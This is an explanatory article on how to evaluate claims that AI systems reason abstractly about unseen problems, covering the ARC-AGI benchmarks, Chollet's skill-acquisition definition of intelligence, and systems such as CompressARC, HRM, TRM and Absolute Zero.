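# How to evaluate claims that AI systems can solve new abstract problems without training on them

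## What does it mean to reason abstractly without training data?

Abstract reasoning is the ability to find the rule behind a few examples and apply it to a case that looks different on the surface. Psychologists have long used pattern puzzles to test it in people. AI researchers adopted the method because a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule should be hard to answer from memory. When a system does well on such puzzles, its developer or the press often reports that it solves problems unlike anything in its training data. Some of these reports are right, but the same wording can describe both weak and strong claims, which need different evidence.

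A claim from September 2026 can serve as the example. On the day OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation behind a well-known series of reasoning tests published its own results for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* credits Astra with an ability to "turn unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic world models". The environments are small turn-based games on a coloured grid. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Astra's best score was 99.9% in one test set-up and 62.7% in another. Readers can take "unfamiliar" in at least four ways:

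1. Astra had never seen these particular games. Support for this comes from secrecy: the testers keep the games away from developers and look for leaks.
2. Astra had never seen this kind of game. Secrecy is little help here. One needs to know what the training data held, or else to have a test that differs from everything a developer could have practised on.
3. Astra had learned from no examples made by people. Only a full record of where the training material came from could establish this.
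4. Astra had no earlier training at all and learned everything from the game in front of it. The evidence would be code that outsiders can run from a random start, which exists for small research systems such as CompressARC.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, rules out the last two. It attributes the model to years of work on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and language models are pretrained largely on text that people wrote. Astra had probably never seen the particular games. ARC Prize scored it on "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish. But outside companies' models are given these games whenever the foundation tests them, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that this creates some risk of leakage for the equivalent set in an earlier test.

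It is much harder for anyone outside OpenAI to tell whether Astra had seen this kind of game before. ARC Prize designs each game to differ from existing video games and from its own other games. But it also puts sample games online that anyone can play, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* dates an early preview to the summer of 2025. A developer could therefore have practised on the format for about a year.

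Much of this does not reach the public. The Spanish-language news site Infobae, in *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026), described the test as one that confronts an AI with challenges it never saw before, which is fair if it refers to the particular games. ASCII.jp claimed in its headline, *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, that the model surpasses humans in the "power to take on the unknown". Both articles then explain the two scores, and the Japanese one adds that the result does not amount to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can). According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached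 AGI, though he was speaking of the whole model rather than this one test.

People understandably hear the stronger claim because it is how they would judge a person. When a stranger solves a new kind of puzzle, onlookers assume the stranger probably hasn't practiced on thousands of similar ones recently, so they credit the stranger with general ability. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test and co-founded ARC Prize, makes the point with chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player had to learn it and must have general intelligence. The same inference fails for a machine whose designers may have built the skill in.

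### One puzzle and what came before it

In a puzzle of the sort Chollet published, the solver sees three pairs of grids. In the first pair, the left grid shows a blue square outline on black, and the right grid shows the same outline with its inside coloured yellow. The second pair repeats this with a lopsided outline. The third has two outlines, one with a gap in it, and only the closed one turns yellow inside. The solver then gets a new grid with five outlines, some with gaps, and has to draw the answer. The rule is to fill the closed outlines with yellow. People need about 30 seconds for an average task in the first ARC test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

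An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs improve on some body of data. Testing means giving the model problems and scoring its answers, normally with the weights fixed. (Some systems go on adjusting their weights during the test, using only what the puzzle itself supplies. This is test-time training.)

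Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text or other data. For the filling puzzle, that text may well include programming tutorials on the "paint bucket" tool, which does almost the same thing, published puzzles in the same format, and discussions of their answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Grid puzzles suit this method because a computer can compare two grids instantly and generate millions of new puzzles.

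Test-time compute is the computation a model does on a problem after training. On the filling puzzle, a model might first try the rule "colour the largest shape", find that it doesn't fit the third pair, and try another. The amount of computation can vary widely. Chollet and colleagues describe one grid task on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

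Whether a problem is new depends on the model's training data, so the word "new" has no definite meaning until someone states what that data is. If the only puzzles a model was trained on involved mirroring and rotating shapes, the filling puzzle is out-of-distribution, which means that it comes from a different source than the training data or follows different rules. The same puzzle is routine for a model trained on 10,000 computer-made filling puzzles, even if this exact one was not among them.

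Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, give the same illustration with school mathematics. A model that has seen three word problems of a certain type may still have to reason through the fourth. After 10,000, it may be able to solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. They treat this as a form of contamination, though a milder one than when the test items themselves appear in the training data.

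ARC Prize believes that something similar has happened to its first two tests. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this by having a model invent and solve tasks like the public ones, training on the reasoning behind the solutions that a checker confirms, and repeating the process. After millions of such tasks, the secret test items are so similar to the practised ones that keeping them secret no longer protects the test much. The foundation's evidence includes a Gemini 3 transcript in which the model used the ARC code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC data, but much weaker evidence of practice on a massive scale, since reading the public tasks and some commentary on them would have been enough to pick up the code.

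### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, tried to build this dependence on past learning into the definition of intelligence itself. His complaint was that the field measured skill, and that developers can buy skill. With enough training data, or enough hand-written knowledge, they can reach a high score on nearly any fixed task, and the score then says little about how well the system copes with anything else. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

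skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a stated range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter more.

Priors are whatever the system already has at the start that helps with the task, such as a grasp of inside and outside for the filling puzzle. Experience is the useful information the system takes in while it learns the task, so a tenth copy of the same example adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not determine. Chollet defines all three in terms of the length of computer programs. For the difficulty, one takes the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly and measures how much must be added for it to handle the test too, as a fraction of the whole solution. The difficulty is zero if the program already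 handles the test without additions.

Suppose two systems both solve the filling puzzle, one after three pairs and the other after 10,000 practice puzzles. They have equal skill, but the second has taken in more information relevant to the task, so its denominator is larger. Its numerator is probably smaller too, because the shortest program that fits 10,000 filling puzzles almost certainly fills sealed areas, which already solves the test. With three pairs, several rules still fit, and the shortest may be wrong. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarizes the ratio as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and structural priors, and notes that researchers could quantify these terms in other ways.

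Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores a reply to every position has none, because its author has already covered every situation that could arise. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as more filling puzzles from the same generator. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he saw it only in living things, especially humans.

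Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new to a system and those that are new to its developer as well. A developer may know about a situation and prepare the system for it, even if the system has never encountered it. Chollet calls generalisation "developer-aware" when the situation is new to both, and he wants tests of intelligence to aim at this. The standard is demanding because a developer who knows that a test consists of grid puzzles about sealed areas can prepare a system for them without seeing a test item.

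### Can anyone measure what a model already knows?

The main objection to this approach is practical. Applying the formula to Astra would require knowing how much of what it absorbed in training bears on small grid games, and nobody can determine that from the weights. Even with the training data, the calculation would require finding shortest programs, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can do this. Whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience hardly matters, because the formula adds the two. Their sum is unknown, and it is presumably very large for a model trained on much of the web. Chollet conceded part of this from the start, calling a full measurement of priors "generally impractical".

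He proposed comparing only systems with similar priors, and designing tests that keep priors and experience roughly equal. A test can require only what he calls core knowledge, the grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry that children have by about age four, so that nobody gains from schooling or culture. It can also give every test-taker the same few examples. If each task follows a different rule, practice on one should help little with the next. When test-takers start with about the same knowledge and experience, a higher score means that a system has made better use of them.

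This reply works fairly well for small systems whose makers disclose all their training data. For the largest commercial models, it depends on the assumption that nobody can practise for the test, which ARC Prize no longer makes about its older benchmarks. Its newest benchmark partly addresses this problem by counting actions. Each move in a game gives the system experience, so testers can record how much experience it needed after first encountering the game and compare that with people. The count doesn't include what the system already knew before that encounter.

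*ARC-AGI-3* also uses program length to check novelty. If a single program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too alike. This check is sensible, but it compares the games with one another and cannot show how different they are from OpenAI's training data. In 2019, Chollet listed a related weakness of his first test, which was that he had no measure of how much generalisation its tasks required. So these tests can roughly rank systems, but the formula's value for any system remains unknown.

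In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Judging claims about new problems requires only this weaker point.

### From a score to a capability

If a system does well on the filling puzzle and a hundred others like it, several things must still be true before its score supports the claim that it can reason abstractly about new problems.

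The test items must be unseen in the sense the claim requires. A test can fail this requirement if the items, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. If the claim is about new kinds of task, the test can also fail because the system was trained heavily on tasks of the same kind.

A fair test depends partly on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. When people who already know a task write a harness for it, the score partly reflects their own insight. The Decoder reports a trial with Duke University in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A harness can also hide an ability. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also keep its internal reasoning between requests. Which set-up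 is fairer depends on whether the goal is to compare models on equal terms or to find out what Astra can do.

A system must be able to solve a problem repeatedly. If it solves a puzzle on only one attempt in five, a report of its best run will not show this. In the stricter set-up, ARC Prize measured Astra at 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5% with it set to "low". It is odd that the lower setting scored higher, and with one published figure per setting, readers cannot tell whether the difference reflects chance or a real effect.

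Finally, the test must distinguish reasoning from other ways of reaching the answer. Nwadike and colleagues separate memorisation, which is near-exact recall, from comprehension, by which they mean learned associations that survive rewording. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. Because all three can produce the correct grid, Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to examine the steps as well as the answer. Evaluators can only partly do this for Astra's 99.9% score, because ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the model carried from one request to the next.

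Sound reasoning in these games might also fail to carry over to other work. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for language models, thought the system impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robustly it can build models of unfamiliar worlds, and he suspects it will have a good deal of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

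## Has any system solved abstract puzzles without training data?

At least one system, CompressARC, has done so, though it solves only about a fifth of the puzzles and its designers built a good deal of knowledge into it. It starts from random weights, receives a single puzzle and nothing else, and produces an answer after about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*). Other systems have similar labels, such as "zero pretraining" or "zero data", but some of them learned from hundreds of other puzzles and others began as fully pretrained language models.

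Most of the scores below come from ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC test, which consists of grid puzzles like the filling puzzle. A system gets two guesses per answer, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. Researchers usually report results on the public evaluation set, 400 puzzles whose answers are online. This is a serious problem for a language model trained on web text, because it may have seen the answers. The problem is smaller for a system trained from scratch, because its developers know exactly what data they trained it on, although they can still tune their design to the public puzzles.

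### Why a short description can contain the rule

CompressARC relies on the principle of minimum description length, which favours the explanation of the data that takes the fewest bits to write down.

A simple puzzle might consist of rows of eight cells, each black or white, so that each row takes eight bits. In each of three example pairs, the output is the mirror image of the input. A fourth input comes without its output. The task is to write the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle. The program must reproduce the seven known rows exactly, but it can print anything in place of the missing one.

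One program stores the seven known rows, which takes 56 bits, and leaves the eighth black. If the instruction to leave a row black takes 2 bits, the total is 58. Another program stores only the four inputs, which takes 32 bits, and prints each one followed by its mirror image. If the mirroring instruction takes 12 bits, the total is 44. This program fills in the missing row with the mirror image of the fourth input, which is the right answer, even though the task allowed any answer there. A program that mirrored the first three inputs and left the last output black would need a few more than 44 bits, because it would have to state the exception.

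With only one example, using the rule no longer makes the program shorter. Storing the three known rows takes 26 bits, while the mirroring program takes 28 (16 for the two inputs and 12 for the instruction). The shortest program now stores the known rows and gets the answer wrong.

The programming language matters too. If it has no command for mirroring, the program must spell out where every cell goes, which takes 36 bits instead of 12. With three examples, the mirroring program then takes 68 bits, and copying again takes fewer. So whoever designs the language partly decides in advance which rules count as simple. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's language by hand.

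### How CompressARC works

Searching through all possible programs would take far too long. CompressARC instead uses a neural network with 76,000 weights, and trains a new copy for every puzzle:

1. The program creates a block of random numbers. Each number has an average and a spread that training can adjust.
2. The network turns this block into probabilities. For every cell in every grid, including the missing one, it gives the chance of each colour.
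3. The program estimates how many bits it would take to describe the puzzle this way.
4. It adjusts the averages, the spreads and the network's weights slightly in whatever direction lowers that number, and goes back to the second step. It does this 2,000 times.
5. Along the way it keeps a tally of the answers that the network produces, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones, and submits the two at the top.

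The quantity in the third step is

L = KL( N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I) ) + cross-entropy

The KL term measures how far the block's distribution, with averages μ and spreads Σ, has moved from plain noise. It is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the block, and it is zero if the block is still plain noise. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors on the known cells. Correcting a cell takes one bit if the network gives the right colour a probability of 50%, and less than 0.02 bits if it gives 99%. The sum doesn't include the missing answer, because the program doesn't have it.

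Liao and Gu follow the process on a puzzle in which lines divide a grid into boxes and the colour of each box depends on its position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right, yellow on the left. After 50 steps the network reproduced the lines. By step 350 it mostly put the right colours in the outer boxes. At the end of training, nearly all of the block had gone back to noise, and the rest encoded the positions of the lines and a table of which colour belongs to which direction. This is very close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, however, a needed part of the block also turned to noise, and the system then typically missed the answer.

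CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier public training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report these two figures as "20-34%", and give its score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 as 4%. With 1,000 guesses instead of two, it would have solved about a third of the evaluation puzzles, so it sometimes produces a right answer but doesn't choose it as one of its two guesses.

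The formula leaves out one large item, the weights, and Liao and Gu admit that this is "somewhat reckless". Eight full-size grids in ten colours take about 24,000 bits to write down cell by cell, and 76,000 weights would take more than that even at one bit each. The network could therefore, in principle, memorise the known grids in its weights without the formula counting them. Liao and Gu believe that some information did move from the block into the weights in one puzzle. The network's design is probably the main obstacle to such memorisation.

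### What the designers supplied

The network treats all colours except black alike, treats all orientations of a puzzle alike, and ignores the order of the examples. Any difference in how it treats red and blue, or left and right, has to come from the block of numbers, where it takes extra bits. This design pushes the system towards general rules, but it also builds in knowledge about ARC puzzles that a less specialised system would have to learn from data.

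Liao and Gu built in much more than this. One layer of the network shifts a grid by a single cell, and another carries values across the grid in eight directions. Before training starts, the program checks whether every output has the same size as its input and, if so, fixes the size of the answer. It also rules out any colour that doesn't appear in the puzzle. Liao and Gu think specific layers give the system abilities such as joining dots with lines, cropping, and continuing a pattern over a short distance. The system cannot count, rotate or mirror a shape, or tell whether areas are connected. So it would fail a two-dimensional version of the mirror puzzle, even though it treats a mirrored puzzle like the original. It would probably also fail the filling puzzle, which depends on telling closed outlines from open ones.

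CompressARC never trains on the 400 public training puzzles, but its designers used them to decide which layers to build. In Chollet's terms, this turned the designers' experience into the system's priors.

It is hard to say how much of the 20% comes from the design. Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard network for image processing, only on the example pairs of each puzzle, and it solved 0.75%. But the U-Net lacked both the special layers and the bit-counting objective, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It also automatically scored zero wherever the input and output grids differed in size.

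Liao and Gu's table of results also includes a brute-force search through rules that scored 40% on the private evaluation set in 2024, with no neural network and no training data. Such programs try out combinations of grid operations that people wrote for ARC puzzles. Using no training data is therefore not impressive in itself, and a high score may only mean that someone wrote down the right operations. CompressARC seems more interesting because it has to learn how to combine its operations from as few as two examples, though it does so only within a family of rules that its designers had prepared it for.

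### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They reported that the model, which has 27 million weights, scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. They credited this result to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module handles planning and a fast one fills in details. The model also revises its draft answer by feeding it back into itself, and a learned signal determines when to stop.

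*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports ARC Prize's test of HRM on puzzles that are not online. The model scored 32% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score was nine points lower than on the public puzzles, a drop at the high end of normal because the two sets are not equally difficult. If HRM had been overfitted to the public puzzles, ARC Prize would have expected it to score something like 10% or less.

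The explanation for it did not hold up as well. ARC Prize removed or replaced one part of the system at a time and measured the public score again:

- An ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models) of the same size came within about 5 points of the two-speed design.
- Allowing a single revision of the draft answer, instead of none, added 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
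- HRM trains on altered copies of each puzzle, with the grids turned or flipped or the colours swapped. Cutting these from 1,000 per puzzle to 300 made almost no difference, and even 30 came close to the best result.
- The original training set contained 960 puzzles, 400 of which were the evaluation puzzles themselves. Without the other 560, the score fell from 41% to 31%.

ARC Prize attributes most of the score in the last result to "memorizing solutions" to the puzzles on which it tested the model, but HRM never trained on the test answers. It trained only on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, which every solver is supposed to see. HRM could see these pairs only during training, because at test time it receives just the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. It therefore has to learn during training which rule the code stands for. *How to Train Your HRM*, a paper on the 2026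 ICLR conference site, likewise treats training on the evaluation puzzles as necessary, because each puzzle involves a new rule. It also considers training a specialised model for every puzzle.

This makes HRM a form of test-time training, as ARC Prize points out when it compares the model with CompressARC. It also means that HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training. Unlike CompressARC, HRM learned all its puzzles together, so even in the run that scored 31%, a pattern learned from one evaluation puzzle could help with another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle alone would lower the score to about 21%, but did not have time to try it.

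### Smaller models and the help of other puzzles

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reduced HRM to a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Given the question, a current answer and a scratchpad of numbers, TRM updates the scratchpad six times and then revises the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 48 times. On the public evaluation sets, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A larger network that predicted the answer directly scored 21% and 0%.

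Jolicoeur-Martineau gives TRM's size as 7 million weights, less than 0.01% of the size of some language models that it outscored. The developer mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls this figure misleading because it leaves out the codes that identify the puzzles. Like HRM, TRM learns a separate code for every altered copy of every puzzle. The settings in Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper are 960 puzzles, up to 1,000 versions of each, and 512 numbers per code, so the codes could add up to about 490 million numbers. TRM is still far smaller than the language models when these are counted, but the gap is narrower than the 7 million figure implies, and those models can do much besides grid puzzles.

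TRM also chooses its final answer by a vote over its answers to the altered copies. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined the version of TRM that ARC Prize had verified and found that this voting accounts for a substantial part of the score. But ARC Prize had found that in HRM the votes mattered much less than the altered copies used in training. It is therefore risky to assume that an explanation for one model also applies to the other, however similar they look.

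mvakde's own model casts doubt on the loops as well. It is a plain transformer that does not revise its answers, and it reached 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It also reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier version, which mvakde, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had trained for about $2, scored 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These are the developer's own figures, though the code is public. If they are right, the loops that seemed so important in HRM are one way to reach such a score, and a more modern transformer with a good way of representing the grid is another. When mvakde replaced the model's three-dimensional coding of cell positions with a one-dimensional one, the score dropped to 24%. Removing the puzzle codes had the same effect.

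mvakde also ran the kind of experiment that ARC Prize had not had time for, though on a different model. Trained on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC is, the transformer scored only 20%. This is what CompressARC achieves and almost exactly what ARC Prize had guessed for HRM. The agreement may be partly luck, since the systems differ and mvakde gives the result in a single line. But it suggests that more than half of the 44% depends on learning from other puzzles. ARC Prize had concluded from its own test that such transfer brings only "limited benefits", but that test removed the outside puzzles and left the 400 evaluation puzzles together.

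The label "zero-pretraining" is therefore too broad. Chollet and colleagues apply it to CompressARC, HRM and TRM, and describe the method as fitting a network to a task "using only examples of that task". This is true of CompressARC, but HRM and TRM learned from roughly a thousand human-made puzzles, and mvakde notes that the public training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation set. Learning from so few puzzles is a real achievement when language models need vast amounts of text, but it is still learning from data, done efficiently.

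### Models that write their own exercises

"Zero data" means something different again in work on language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to continue a model's training without exercises written by people. The model makes up programming tasks, tries to solve them, and learns from both activities.

Every task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three. Suppose the program sorts a list and drops the smallest number, so that the input 5, 2, 9 gives the output 5, 9. The model may get the program and the input and have to predict the output. It may get the program and the output and have to find an input that produces it, in which case 9, 5, 1 would also be correct. Or it may get several inputs and their outputs, with a short description, and have to write the program. In each case the computer checks the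 answer by running the code, so no person has to grade it.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with further penalties for bad formatting. The reward for inventing a task depends on s, the share of attempts on which the model solves it:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task that the model solves on one attempt in four gets a reward of 0.75, and one that it solves on seven attempts in eight gets 0.125. Tasks that the model always or never solves get zero. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest rewards to tasks that the model rarely solves.

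A 7-billion-weight model started with only one supplied example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised its average score on standard maths and coding tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Most of the improvement came in mathematics, even though the model practised only on code. The best comparable model trained on human-made exercises used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6%.

But the procedure requires a pretrained large language model to start from. Zhao and colleagues mainly used versions of Qwen2.5, including one specialised in programming. That version already solved 80.5% of the problems in one of the coding tests before it had invented any tasks. The "zero" therefore describes only the reinforcement learning after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues call the maths and coding tests out-of-distribution, which is fair relative to the tasks the model invented but not relative to what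 it had learned in pretraining.

The results also varied with the starting model. Specialised Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2. This fits the idea that self-made exercises partly draw out abilities the models learned in pretraining, but doesn't prove it. The tests did not include ARC puzzles, so the results are not direct evidence about abstract puzzles of that kind.

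Several groups have since extended the method. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to systems that look things up, and is described as working "without training data". Here that means without questions and answers written by people, because the system still uses external search engines. *G-Zero* (2026) extends the method to open-ended writing, where no program can check the result, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the roles of setting and solving tasks.

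Researchers disagree about whether such training can continue for long. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), such methods, including Absolute Zero, improve quickly and then become unstable or collapse after a few rounds, because the tasks increasingly tend to be trivial or unsolvable. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) is about the same problem. Zhao and colleagues designed their reward to discourage both kinds of task, and found that their 7- and 14-billion-weight models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off. These accounts could both be right if the collapse comes later.

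The table sets out what each system started with. The scores are not directly comparable, because they come from different task sets.

| System | Pretraining | Puzzle data | Built-in assumptions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, by Liao and Gu | None | Only the puzzle it is solving, without the answer | Colours, orientation and example order don't matter; hand-made layers; rules about grid size and colours | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation: 20% |
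| HRM, as tested by ARC Prize | None | Example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, in the public run | Altered copies of puzzles; a code for each puzzle; repeated revision | ARC-AGI-1: 41% public, 32% semi-private; ARC-AGI-2 semi-private: 2% |
| TRM, by Jolicoeur-Martineau | None | ARC puzzles, including the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, and 160 related ones | Much the same as HRM, with a simpler network | Public evaluation: 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 |
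| Plain transformer, by mvakde | None | ARC puzzles, including the evaluation puzzles' example pairs, and related ones | Altered copies; a code for each puzzle; three-dimensional position coding | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation: 44%, or 20% when trained on each puzzle alone; ARC-AGI-2: 7% |
| Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues | Full language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Coder) | No ARC puzzles; self-made programming tasks | Three types of task; automatic checking by running code | Maths and coding tests: 50.4% on average, up from 40.2% |

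## What do the ARC-AGI tests measure, and how have scores moved?

CompressARC, HRM and TRM were all tested on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the three tests in the series. In every ARC test, the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule in an unfamiliar task. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 provide all the evidence at the start, while in ARC-AGI-3 the test-taker has to collect it by acting.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

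The filling puzzle is typical of ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019. Its grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and more complicated rules. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the solver to reason in several steps, apply rules in sequence, and interpret symbols. In an invented example, a harder version of the filling puzzle has a strip of small shapes along the top, each next to a colour. The solver has to notice that the strip is a key, fill each closed outline with the colour its shape stands for, and leave empty any outline whose shape isn't in the strip. People need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, ten times as long as for one from ARC-AGI-1.

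ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games on a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each action produces a new picture, sometimes with a short animation. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize describes one of these games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to work out which ones respond to the keys, which are walls, what a guard does, and what ends the level. People solving grid puzzles don't have to discover the goal, because they know from the start that it is to draw the missing grid. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones, so they have to remember it.

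The designers try to use only core knowledge, which for these games also includes gravity, bouncing and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They ban letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The games may well require other knowledge, though. Levels, an undo button and, in at least one game, three lives are video game conventions. Experienced players will recognise them, and so may a model trained on text about them.

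Each game also has to be new. Under the program-length check, two games whose separate solutions take 300 and 500 lines are too alike if a single program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both. Taken literally, this check is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves the one that took 500 lines, so if 500 was the fewest possible, no program for both can be as short as 400. When the separate solutions are as short as they can be, the check rejects only games that share practically the same solution, so the designers have to judge looser similarities themselves.

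They also guard against luck. Simulated players press buttons at random for up to a million steps, and random play is supposed to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Opening levels can be easier (in one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries). StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, had won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 through well-organised trial and error. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

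### Hidden games and verified scores

Each test has a public part and hidden parts. For ARC-AGI-2, eWeek lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three more sets of 120 puzzles each, one public, one semi-private and one private. A much smaller share of ARC-AGI-3 is public, with 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and keeps the private ones for its competition.

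The public games are only a demonstration. They are easier than the hidden ones, and ARC Prize deliberately left out many of the hidden games' mechanics. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in ARC Prize's official set-up, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores on its official leaderboard, and to illustrate their limits it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

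Companies had been announcing their own ARC scores, often using different puzzles and prompts. In November 2025 ARC Prize responded with a verification programme, under which it recognises a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on a hidden set. A panel of academics audits the procedure. Its first members were the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra.

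The same announcement welcomed donations from five AI laboratories whose models the foundation tests. ARC Prize says the money does not influence testing or scores. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't see the hidden games, so they must rely heavily on the panel, whose members ARC Prize recruited. The published record is mildly reassuring. In March 2026, ARC Prize scored the largest laboratories' models below 1%. In September, it published Astra's 62.7% alongside the 99.9%, although OpenAI would have preferred to see only the higher score.

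### How actions become a score

ARC-AGI-1 and 2 simply count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 uses a measure called RHAE, for Relative Human Action Efficiency, which compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needs. For each level that the system completes, the launch version of the rule is

level score = (h ÷ a)², but never more than 1

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took. If the human needs 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 scores 100%. One that needs 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)², which is 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Without the square they would get 50% and 10%. ARC Prize wanted a steeper penalty for systems that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

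The 1% case is mostly theoretical because, to save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that hasn't finished by then scores zero for the level, so when the same human figure sets both the limit and the score, the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which later levels count for more:

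game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here S₁ is the score on the first level, S₂ the score on the second, and so on. ARC Prize's example uses five levels. Suppose a system completes the first two at human pace, takes twice as many actions as the human on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%, although it finished three of the five levels. The overall result is the unweighted average over all games.

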